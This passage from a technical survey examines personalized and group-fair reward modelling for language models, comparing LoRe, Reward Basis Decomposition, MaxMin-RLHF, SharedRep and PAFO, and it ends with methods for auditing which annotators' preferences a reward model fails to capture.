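where $e(x,y)$ is the vector from a frozen base model, $V$ is a matrix with $K$ columns and $w_u$ is a list of $K$ numbers. Each column of $V$ is a direction in the representation, which might run from short answers to long ones or from casual to formal. All users share these directions and differ only in their weights $w_u$. The number of directions, $K$, is the rank. At rank 8, $V$ has 32,768 entries, but each user adds only eight more.

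In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method from recommender systems. They minimize the Bradley-Terry loss over $V$ and all the users' weights at once, using data that record who made each choice. For a new user, they keep $V$ fixed and fit only that user's weights. Their loss averages over each user's comparisons and then over users, so someone with ten comparisons counts as much in the fit of $V$ as someone with a thousand.

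### How one constraint rules out opposite tastes

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. With a single shared direction, each user's only possible weight is 1, so a response gets the same score for every user, even though the model nominally has separate weights for each.

If the one shared direction measures directness, LoRe has to give the same weight to the 60 people who want a fault stated directly and the 40 who want it stated courteously. The data show who chose the courteous version, but no function in the hypothesis class can represent the difference between the two groups. If weights can be negative, the direct group can have a weight of 1 and the courteous group a weight of −1.

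Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on 60 simulated users who judged the same 1,200 responses. Each user liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, and users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the pairs. At rank 1, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, about the same as guessing, while a model with signed weights predicted 89%.

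LoRe also reached 89% at rank 2, because it can then learn a direction $v$ and its opposite, $-v$. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the reward direction $0.9v - 0.1v = 0.8v$, and a user with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gets $-0.8v$. More generally, requiring the weights to sum to one removes one free number per user, and one extra shared direction restores it. For any finite set of users, LoRe with $K+1$ directions can therefore express whatever signed weights can express with $K$ directions.

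The simulated users were close to an ideal case for showing the effect. At rank 1, signed weights can produce only one ranking of the responses and its reverse, apart from ties. Since that was enough to predict 89% of choices, most users must have belonged to one of two groups with opposite preferences.

Signed weights also make the individual columns of $V$ harder to interpret. Many combinations of directions and weights produce the same scores, so only products such as $Vw_u$ have meaning, not the columns by themselves.

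### Results for real users

Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into two parts, $w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$. All users share $\bar w$, while $\delta_u$ is specific to one user. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives an ordinary model with a single score, so the drop in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contribute.

Eldagla and colleagues applied the method to two datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM, which Elle also used, covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Community Alignment covers about 15,000 people in five countries. The researchers took 200 users from its English-language data, with a median of 225 comparisons each. They used frozen vectors from a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B for both datasets.

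On Community Alignment, removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The terms didn't become useful when the researchers removed the penalty on them or tested only the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. The researchers also scored each user's held-out choices with a direction fitted to another user. For simulated users, a user's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

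For 60 new users, the researchers froze everything except the personal term. Compared with using $\bar w$ alone, accuracy fell by 1.2 points when they fitted this term to five comparisons and by 0.5 points when they fitted it to 50.

The shared direction predicted the new users' choices 2.9 points more accurately than the Skywork model's own head, although it was trained without their data. A developer who compares a personalized model only with the reward model it started from could therefore mistake the gain from a better shared direction for successful personalization.

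LoRe did worse than the Skywork head on Community Alignment at every rank above 1. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, compared with 72.5% and 67% for Reward Basis Decomposition. LoRe overfit its training data. At rank 8, $V$ has more entries than there were training comparisons (about 27,000), and the researchers ran LoRe without a penalty on the weights. The sign constraint doesn't explain the gap, because LoRe had enough directions to get around it.

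### Why personal terms may add nothing

One explanation is that these people mostly agree, or disagree too inconsistently to predict. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into random halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did. But random halves contain similar mixtures of people, so this would happen even if the users fell into opposed camps. The comparison with another user's direction is better evidence, because opposed camps would have produced a clear gap there. Keeping only English-language data may also have removed some differences between countries.

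The researchers also tested whether the cause was too little data from each user. They chose a direction in the PRISM vectors, removed what the vectors already contained along it and added an artificial preference signal, positive for one group of users and negative for the other. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so this was enough data to find a preference of this kind.

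However, the planted preference was very strong. Its signal was half as long as a typical difference between two responses' vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is usually about 1/64 of its length, so the signal was roughly 30 times larger than would be expected by chance. The signal also appeared in every comparison. If a real preference matters in only 4% of comparisons, a user with 15 comparisons reveals it less than once on average.

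Another possible explanation is that the vectors never encoded the preferences. Skywork's developers trained the model to produce one score for everybody, which does little to make it preserve distinctions that divide people evenly. The planted signal can't test this explanation, because the researchers added the signal directly to the finished vectors.

These results make it unlikely that the Skywork vectors contain large individual differences that affect most choices. They don't rule out tastes that matter only occasionally, or tastes that the base model had already discarded. Eldagla and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to what their method could recover from this representation and these data.

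### Studies that report gains

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single score shared by all users, even though users had supplied fewer than four training examples each on average.

Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in the released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected one reached the model inside brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone, in both the training data and the held-out data. When they corrected the error, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, level with the base reward model.

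According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the error had affected the published results. The size of its effect on each result is unclear, since the published figure for PRISM was 71% rather than 98%.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) also found no advantage for LoRe on PRISM in a separate comparison, reported in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model instead of freezing the representation. The table also includes PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of prototype users.

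| Model | PRISM accuracy in Bose and colleagues | PRISM accuracy in Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everybody | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 61.4% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| Variational reward factorization | Not tested | 61.8% |

The last row shows Lee and colleagues' own method. It represents each user as a probability distribution, which is wider when the user has made few or inconsistent choices. The user's weight on each shared reward function depends on how close the user's distribution is to that function's distribution. The method predicted 62.9% of the choices that 40 paid workers made between summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 60.9% for a single score.

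These gains of about two points are the best evidence here that separate weights help with real people. They may not come entirely from the weights, because the method also changes the loss. If a user's weights are spread over shared rewards that disagree about a comparison, that comparison has less influence on the fit. This limits the damage from unreliable estimates, but it also means that people with mixed tastes may have less influence on the shared rewards.

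Gains are much larger for simulated users. On PersonalLLM, a dataset in which each user's taste is a mixture of ten existing reward models, Lee and colleagues' method reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for a single score. The mixture weights in this dataset are non-negative and sum to one, exactly as LoRe assumes, so good results on it don't show that a model can handle opposite tastes.

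### Raising the worst-off group's reward

If individuals supply too little data, a developer can pool people with similar tastes. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A separate model for each person is imprecise because it is trained on little data, and a single model for everybody can fit the preferences of minorities poorly. A model for each cluster of similar users lies in between.

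Someone still has to decide how one language model should serve several groups. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a reward $r_u$ to each group $u$ and then trains the language model $\pi$ to raise the lowest group's average reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The argument for the method is that when groups want different things, a single reward represents the dominant group, and that a fair system should prioritize the group that does worst.

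Suppose 90% of annotators value response A at 1, C at 0.7 and B at 0, while the other 10% value B at 1, C at 0.6 and A at 0. A single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks A first, because A beats both alternatives by 90% to 10%. Always producing A gives the majority a value of 1 and the minority 0. If we ignore the penalty, MaxMin-RLHF produces C 91% of the time and B 9% of the time, which lowers the majority's average to 0.64 and raises the minority's to the same level.

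That answer would be the same whether the minority made up 1% or 50% of annotators, because the objective doesn't include group size. Whether this is a strength depends on one's ethics. Park and colleagues analyse both kinds of rule, including one that maximizes total reward and Leximin, which helps the worst-off person first, then the next worst-off, and so on.

Preference data also can't determine which group is worst off, because adding 1 to all the minority's scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. In the example, this would make response A worth 1 to both groups, and MaxMin-RLHF would then always produce A, the minority's least favourite response. Developers therefore need a further rule for comparing scores between groups.

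### Sharing data between groups

MaxMin-RLHF can also fail a small group because it fits each group's reward only to that group's comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the original MaxMin-RLHF experiments, in which a majority likes positive film reviews and a minority likes short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the two groups did roughly equally well.

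Their alternative uses the same structure as LoRe, with groups in place of users. All groups share a matrix of directions $B$, and group $u$ has reward weights $Bw_u$, where the entries of $w_u$ are again non-negative and add up to one. Comparisons from every group help fit $B$, so a small group needs only enough data to estimate its few mixing weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues also state a guarantee in which every group's estimation error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. This can't be right for very small groups. A group with a single comparison would get the same guarantee as the majority, even though one comparison can't determine the group's mixing weights.

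They tested the method with simulated groups on three tasks. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts, while the minority also wanted short texts but cared most that they were positive. For school mathematics, both groups gave a little weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority mainly wanted detailed solutions built around questions. In chatbot dialogue, the majority mainly wanted harmless answers and gave some weight to helpfulness, while the minority cared only about helpfulness. The scores below, for reviews and mathematics, measure how well the trained language model satisfied each group.

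| Task | Minority share | Minority: MaxMin | Minority: SharedRep | Majority: MaxMin | Majority: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Reviews | 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| Reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

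Sharing helped the minority most when the minority was small. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority better than sharing did once the minority's share reached 15%, presumably because the group then had enough data of its own. The results are noisy, though, because MaxMin-RLHF's minority score in mathematics fell from 0.239 at a 1% share to 0.137 at 5%, and more data from the minority shouldn't lower its score.

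In these two tasks, the majority's average score usually rose too. In the review task, this is probably because the researchers designed both groups to like short texts, so a better estimate of the minority's reward also steers the language model towards something the majority wants. However, in dialogue with a 1% minority, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329.

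By another measure, sharing also hurt the majority in reviews and mathematics. Mukherjee and colleagues counted how often each method's responses scored higher than those of a language model trained on the true rewards. In the review task with a 10% minority, sharing lowered the majority's rate from 40% to 32%. In mathematics with a 5% minority, it lowered the majority's rate from 30% to 10% and raised the minority's from 5% to 25%.

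### Learning from group specialists

PAFO aims to help minorities without any such drawback. Zhao and colleagues train a specialist reward model for each group, then a single student model that learns from all of them. A minority specialist couldn't serve everyone alone, because on the second dataset it predicted only 49.4% of the majority's choices.

For each training comparison, the specialist for that user's group predicts how likely the user is to prefer each response. The student, which starts as a copy of a minority specialist, learns to match both these probabilities and the recorded choices. It receives a learned vector for each user and some of the user's past choices, so it doesn't need group labels after training.

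| Model | First dataset: minority | First dataset: majority | Second dataset: minority | Second dataset: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for everybody | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalized model | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalized, with extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Most of the improvement over a single score comes from personalization, and PAFO adds about five points for the minorities. When Zhao and colleagues changed the minority's share from 15% to 10% or 20%, PAFO still improved on the personalized model for both groups.

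Its advantage over simple reweighting is less certain. On the first dataset, the minority consists of 15 simulated users with 20 test comparisons each, so the difference between 73.3% and 75.0% is five comparisons out of 300. The researchers also tried only small increases in weight, from 1.1 to 1.3 times normal. A larger increase might have helped the minority more, although on the second dataset even these reduced accuracy for the majority.

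The first dataset is based on PersonalLLM, on which Lee and colleagues also got good results with personal weights. Nobody has yet shown that any method in this comparison can protect a minority of real users.

### Who defines the groups

A worst-group objective protects only the groups that a developer has defined. Suppose the 100 people who judged blunt and courteous criticism include 50 younger and 50 older people, and the developer groups them by age. If each age group contains 30 direct and 20 polite people, both groups prefer the blunt version by 60% to 40%. Their rewards are the same, so neither group is worse off and MaxMin-RLHF gives the same result as ordinary training. The 40 polite people are still outvoted, but a fairness report by age would show no difference between the groups.

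If a developer instead puts a few people with extreme tastes in their own group, those people can determine what the language model does for everyone, because the objective ignores group size.

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer already knows each annotator's group. Clustering people by their choices avoids the need for demographic labels, but the developer still chooses the number of clusters, and the clustering can merge a small group into a larger one. The minority users in Zhao and colleagues' first dataset may have little in common beyond being unusual, in which case a single specialist can't represent them well.

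### What the shared directions leave out

Low-rank models can also omit a taste completely. Suppose 95 of 100 users care only about length, some preferring long answers and some short ones, while the other five care only about courtesy. Each user chooses the response they prefer 73% of the time, and the two features vary independently. If the model has one shared direction and a weight for each user that can be positive or negative, a direction for length lowers the average loss by about 0.105, and one for courtesy lowers it by about 0.006. Training therefore produces a direction for length. The best weight for the five courtesy users is then zero, so the model gives every response the same score for them.

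A second direction would solve the problem, but a developer might not notice that the model needs one. It would raise the five users' accuracy from 50% to 73%, but the overall average by only 1.2 points. That gain is smaller than the variation in Eldagla and colleagues' tuning runs, where the random starting point alone changed validation accuracy by about three points up or down.

Users who join later face a stricter limit, because they can express only the tastes that earlier users' data built into $V$. With $V$ frozen, someone who cares about courtesy could supply thousands of comparisons and still get a score that ignores it. Park and colleagues prove that comparisons from a more diverse set of people improve the shared representation.

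## How to detect whose preferences a reward model has lost

In the last example, the model failed to capture the preferences of five users who cared about courtesy, which barely affected its overall accuracy. To find such a loss, an auditor has to compare the model with individual people's choices. An auditor who has only the finished reward model can learn what it scores highly, for example through exhaustive token search, but not why a preference is missing. More precise tests require the annotators' choices, the model's features, or the ability to question people again or retrain the model.

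### Can the features express what people want?

Suppose the auditor knows how each annotator ranked the responses and has the fixed vectors that a linear head would score. They can then calculate whether any linear score could produce the rankings people want. Nasipuri and colleagues do this by adding an adjustment $\varepsilon_c$, called slack, to the linear score of each response $c$. They look for the weights $\theta$ that need the least total slack:

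$$\min_{\theta,\varepsilon}\ \sum_c |\varepsilon_c| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \theta, x_a - x_b\rangle + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \ge \eta$$

for every pair in which all or most annotators prefer $a$ to $b$. The margin $\eta$ is the smallest score gap that counts as a preference. Each weight must stay between −1 and 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would make the margin meaningless. If the majorities form a cycle, no scores can satisfy every constraint, so the method first drops some of the majority pairs. The slack then reveals nothing about the dropped pairs.

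For example, a mild, a moderate and a blunt reply have directness values of 0, 1 and 2, and most annotators rank them moderate, blunt, mild. A linear score with weight $\theta$ gives them 0, $\theta$ and $2\theta$, so the moderate reply can never come first. If each reply must outscore the next by a margin of at least 0.1, the smallest possible total slack is 0.15, with $\theta = 0.05$. All of the slack goes to the moderate reply, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.20, above the blunt reply's 0.10. The solution therefore also shows which reply a linear score undervalues.

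Zero slack proves that some linear score satisfies every constraint, but slack can be positive even when a linear score can express the preferences. Suppose most annotators rank the replies blunt, moderate, mild. A weight of 1 produces that order with gaps of 1 between adjacent replies, yet at a margin of 1.5 the smallest total slack is still 1. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that if a linear score can express the preferences, the slack is zero exactly when the margin is no larger than the largest margin the weights can achieve.

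The feature differences also give a test that doesn't depend on the margin. For the ranking moderate, blunt, mild, the feature difference is −1 for moderate over blunt and 2 for blunt over mild. Twice the first plus the second is zero. A weight that satisfied both preferences would have a positive product with each difference, so twice the first product plus the second would be positive too. That sum is zero for every weight, so no weight satisfies both. In general, no linear score can satisfy all the constraints exactly when positive multiples of some of the differences sum to zero.

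Nasipuri and colleagues applied the method to pooled preferences, but an auditor could also apply it to one group at a time. If the majority's rankings need no slack and the minority's have a balancing combination, the features can express the majority's preferences but not the minority's. Zero slack is weak evidence for a small group, because a linear score with thousands of features can fit any ranking of a small set of responses, even a random one. Conversely, careless answers can make it seem that the features can't express a group's preferences when they can.

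### What the slack program found in real preferences

The real rankings in Nasipuri and colleagues' experiment come from the Machine Deliberation dataset. Minimizing slack alone isn't enough to produce a good reward model, because slack exists only for responses in the data and a developer can deploy only the weights. The weights that minimize slack may still order many pairs wrongly. The researchers therefore used a second version of the program that also penalizes the linear score for each pair it orders wrongly.

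With all 768 features, the standard Bradley-Terry fit reversed 17.51% of the unanimous and majority preferences, and the second program reversed 1.39%. The paper calls this a 16.12% reduction, but it is a fall of 16.12 percentage points, which removes 92% of the errors. The advantage was much smaller when the researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the number of features:

| Features | Smallest total slack | All pairs reversed: standard fit | All pairs reversed: second program | Unanimous pairs reversed: standard fit | Unanimous pairs reversed: second program |
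|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.0126 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 250 | 0.0112 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 0.0079 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 0.0021 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The slack values look tiny because the margin was only 0.00001. At that margin, a total slack of 0.02 would be enough to rank all 2,000 statements without any features. The 150 features therefore reduce the slack needed by little more than a third, while the 768 features reduce it by about nine tenths.

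This suggests two different causes of error. With 150 features, both methods reverse roughly a quarter of the pairs, so most of the errors probably come from the features. With 768 features, most of the standard fit's errors come from how it chooses the weights. Its loss may not be the only reason, because the researchers capped each weight in the standard fit too and stopped the optimizer after at most 100 steps.

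The near-perfect result at 768 features is also weaker than it looks. Three comparisons between adjacent statements determine a ranking of four, so the 500 questions provide about 1,500 comparisons for 768 weights. A linear score with that many weights could fit much of even an arbitrary set of rankings.

### Reading disagreement from pooled comparisons

Most preference datasets don't record who made each choice. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to detect disagreement anyway by predicting a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(y)$. The loss for a comparison in which an annotator chose $y$ over $y'$ is

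$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate should get a large standard deviation. In the small test where responses were numbers between 0 and 1, the model did predict wide distributions above 0.8, where the annotators' utilities diverged.

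The next test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. A lower share suggests more hidden disagreement. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected that the combined data followed two standards, although its input didn't label which standard applied to each comparison.

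A second version, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The order is the same, but 0.53 now comes from data with a single standard. An auditor can therefore compare datasets within one version of the method, but can't treat any particular value as a sign of disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the predicted spread as a safeguard, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. This penalizes responses that do badly by either standard. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training) and was 68% accurate on helpfulness. The second version, with this cautious score, preferred the harmful response for 13% of the prompts and was 66% accurate.

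The difficulty is that things other than disagreement can also widen the distribution. Suppose a strong reply has a mean of 1, a weak one has a mean of −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The strong reply then beats the weak one 92% of the time. A typical reply with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation would lose to the strong reply 76% of the time and beat the weak one equally often. Suppose a joke loses to the strong reply only 60% of the time and beats the weak one only 60% of the time. The model fits these rates by giving the joke a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.8.

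The percentages can't show whether half the annotators love the joke and half hate it, or whether it is a typical middling reply that annotators found hard to judge, so that they picked at random in 62% of the comparisons that included it. The model also draws the two scores in a comparison independently, so it can't represent that the people who dislike one response are the ones who like another.

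Later work interprets a fitted spread more cautiously. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that when DPO methods fit a scale to the preference data, variation in response length can affect that scale even if the strength of the preferences hasn't changed. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, cite evidence that disagreement in preference datasets often comes from vague tasks, response style or refusals. A wide distribution is still a good reason for someone to read the response, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend.

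### What one answer per person cannot show

No method of analysis can fully solve this problem if each person answers anonymously and only once. Suppose 1,000 people choose between a blunt and a courteous reply, and 500 choose each. Saravanan and colleagues describe three populations that would produce this result:

| Population | Choose the blunt reply | Change their answer when asked again | Choose "no preference" when allowed |
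|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm, opposed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Only the first column appears in ordinary preference data. Asking each person the same question again distinguishes opposed camps from people who waver, and allowing "no preference" as an answer identifies the people who have none. The appropriate response from the developer depends on the population. Averaging is reasonable if people waver, but opposed camps may need separate models.

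The repeated question also measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. Code each choice as 1 or −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance across people of their average answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}),$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two different people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person gives two different answers. If these are 50% and 20%, $\tau$ is 0.6. That could mean that 600 people hold firm, opposed views while 400 choose at random. It could also mean that everyone leans one way or the other and follows that lean 89% of the time, so $\tau$ shows how much lasting disagreement there is but not how many people share in it.

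The formula assumes that each person's second answer is independent of the first. People who remember what they said and repeat it will appear to have firm views. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. Their worst-case guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated answers and 61,000 ordinary ones to classify a single question with 95% confidence when the true values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs. But in simulations with 512 ordinary answers and at most 64 of each other kind, repeats and abstentions together were enough to distinguish the cases reliably.

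### How two different questions can reveal the mix

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under some strong conditions, two different comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences in a population.

Suppose that replies differ only in directness and length. In one population, half the people want directness, half dislike it, and nobody cares about length. In the other, half want long replies, half want short ones, and nobody cares about directness. If two replies have the same length but differ in directness, the first population is sharply divided and the second is indifferent, yet both split 50–50. Every other comparison also splits 50–50 in both populations, so collecting one answer per person could not distinguish them, no matter how many people answered.

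Each person then answers two questions, each offering a direct reply and an indirect one. The direct reply is slightly longer in the first question and slightly shorter in the second.

| Population | Direct reply in question 1 | Direct reply in question 2 | Direct reply in both | Direct reply in one | Direct reply in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided over directness | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
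| Divided over length | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The totals for each question are identical, but the pairs of answers are completely different. To keep track of the pairs, a developer needs only an anonymous code for each annotator.

The theorem assumes that each person's utility is a linear function of the embedding, that everyone's weight vector has the same length, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. The result still holds when people choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A preference that depends on a feature missing from the embedding violates the first assumption, so two questions per person can reveal the mix of tastes only for features the auditor already has. Estimating the mix in more detail requires more people.

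A single graded question can replace the two comparisons. If people say whether they strongly prefer one response, and the developer can control the size of the feature difference, one answer per person identifies the distribution for almost any definition of "strongly". This is practical because many preference datasets already record how strong each preference is.

Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but they assume that everyone's weights have the same length, so nobody can have more at stake overall than anyone else. Procaccia and colleagues don't make this assumption, and they prove that pooled choices can't reveal the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

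### Looking for patterns in the errors

An auditor who has the model's predictions and knows who made each choice can look for people whose choices the model repeatedly gets wrong. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of people prefer a blunt reply to a courteous one. All 60 members of the direct group choose the blunt reply, and all 40 members of the polite group choose the courteous one. If a blunt choice counts as 1 and a courteous choice as 0, each person's residual is that number minus the predicted 0.6, which gives 0.4 in the direct group and −0.6 in the polite group. The residuals sum to zero across everyone, because $60 \times 0.4 = 40 \times 0.6$, so the auditor can see the conflict only by separating the groups.

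Fairness research has a general version of this test. A predictor is multiaccurate if its average residual is close to zero for every group, or every simple function of the input, in a chosen collection. To check this, an auditor trains a second model to predict the predictor's residuals. If the second model succeeds on held-out data, the inputs it relies on show which cases the predictor gets wrong.

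For a reward model with a linear head, the choice of inputs matters a great deal. Let $\Delta_i$ be the feature vector of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one in comparison $i$, and let $\hat p_i$ be the probability the model gave to that choice. If training minimizes the average Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-\hat p_i)\,\Delta_i = \lambda w.$$

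Without a penalty, the right-hand side is zero. The pooled residuals then have no linear relationship with any feature the model uses, however poorly the model fits some people's preferences. An auditor who checks the training residuals against the model's own features will therefore find nothing.

The equation also shows how residuals can help to separate the causes:

- If the pooled residuals are related to a feature in the model's own vectors, a penalty or early stopping has probably held back that feature's weight.
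- If they are related to something else, such as a courtesy rating from human readers, the vectors may lack that information. They may also contain it in a form that a linear head can't use, such as closeness to a moderate level of directness.
- If the pooled residuals average zero but have opposite signs in two groups, one group has outvoted the other.

The equation can miss a reversed preference when the two answers have similar features. In the example with six answers, the fit reversed a unanimous choice, but that choice adds almost nothing to the sum because its $\Delta_i$ is so small. To catch such cases, the auditor has to examine pairs with small feature differences separately.

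Robots that learn from human corrections face a similar problem. A person may push a robot's arm away from a laptop when none of the robot's candidate objectives involves laptops. The robot can estimate how well its best candidate objective explains the push, and learn little from the push if the fit is poor. Applied to reward models, the same idea would flag annotators whose choices no function in the hypothesis class predicts well. Those annotators may have answered carelessly, but if they have an unusual preference, ignoring them would lose it completely. An auditor should therefore ask them more questions.

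Reward model audits already include simple residual tests, such as comparing accuracy by country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* did this for Canadian and Mexican participants. Such a test needs a control, because if enough groups are checked, some will have high error rates by chance. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which studies polarized annotations rather than reward models, checks whether a group explains disagreement better than random splits of the annotators in the same proportions. It also shows why comparing disagreement within each group isn't enough. If all the men give one answer and all the women give another, neither group disagrees internally, so the comparison suggests that there is no polarization.

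Groups may also differ in the prompts and answers they judged. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about specialized topics, get answers full of jargon and tend to like them. If other people rarely see such answers, the data can't show whether those people would like jargon too. A difference in residuals between experts and others could come from the prompts rather than from their preferences.

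### A procedure that separates the three losses

An auditor who can collect new comparisons and retrain the model can combine these tests:

1. Have people from every group judge the same randomly assigned pairs, and ask some questions twice. This removes the problem that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe and shows how predictable people are. If 82% of repeated answers match, people follow a stable preference about 90% of the time, so no model can be expected to predict more than about 90% of their choices.
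2. Fit a separate linear score to each group on the same frozen features, and tune the penalty for each group. Low accuracy on held-out pairs suggests that the features can't express the group's preferences. Too little data can produce the same result, so the auditor should check whether accuracy is still rising as comparisons are added. A planted signal of known strength shows what that amount of data could reveal.
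3. Fit one score to everybody with the developer's usual settings, and measure accuracy for each group. A drop from the previous step shows that the group loses something in the shared fit, but not why.
4. Repeat the shared fit with weaker penalties and longer training. If a group's accuracy recovers, its preference had too little weight. This step can miss reversals that happen without any penalty, so the auditor should also check whether most annotators side with the group on the pairs the model gets wrong. If they do, the group wasn't outvoted.
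5. Train the base model along with the head, or switch to another base model, and fit each group alone again. If one group improves much more than the others, the first set of features was probably missing something that group cares about. Failure to improve doesn't prove the opposite, because both sets of features may lack the same distinction.

The following accuracies are invented to illustrate possible results for three groups. Each row covers one group, using held-out pairs that differ in the quality that group cares about. The best possible accuracy is about 90%.

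| Group | Annotators overall who agree with the group | Group alone | Everyone together | Together, weaker penalty | Group alone, new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 52% | 51% | 51% | 85% |
| Second | 30% | 86% | 27% | 24% | 86% |
| Third | 70% | 84% | 45% | 81% | 85% |

The original features can't express the first group's preference. The model does no better than guessing even when it is trained on that group alone, and the new features fix this. The second group is outvoted by the 70% who disagree with it. The features express its preference well, but the shared score usually matches the majority's preference, and a weaker penalty only makes the match closer. The third group's preference is popular and the features can express it, but the original penalty gave it too little weight.

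Choosing pairs that differ in the relevant quality makes a recovery easier to detect. If such pairs made up only 4% of the test data, the third group's 36-point recovery would raise its overall accuracy by about 1.4 points, which random variation could easily hide in a test on 400 comparisons.

Eldagla and colleagues' experiments come close to the second and third steps. For their simulated users with opposed tastes, a single direction fitted to everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. This is consistent with users outvoting one another on features that can express all their tastes. The real users in PRISM and Community Alignment showed no such gap. The last step has yet to be done. Repeating the test on vectors from an ordinary base model could show whether the differences were missing only from the Skywork vectors.

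Real groups will often show a mixture of these patterns, and, as in the loss decomposition, fixing one loss can expose another. If the first group had been a minority, the new features would have let the model express that group's preference, but the shared score could then have contradicted it. After changing the features, the auditor therefore has to repeat the shared fit and check every group again, including those that had lost nothing.
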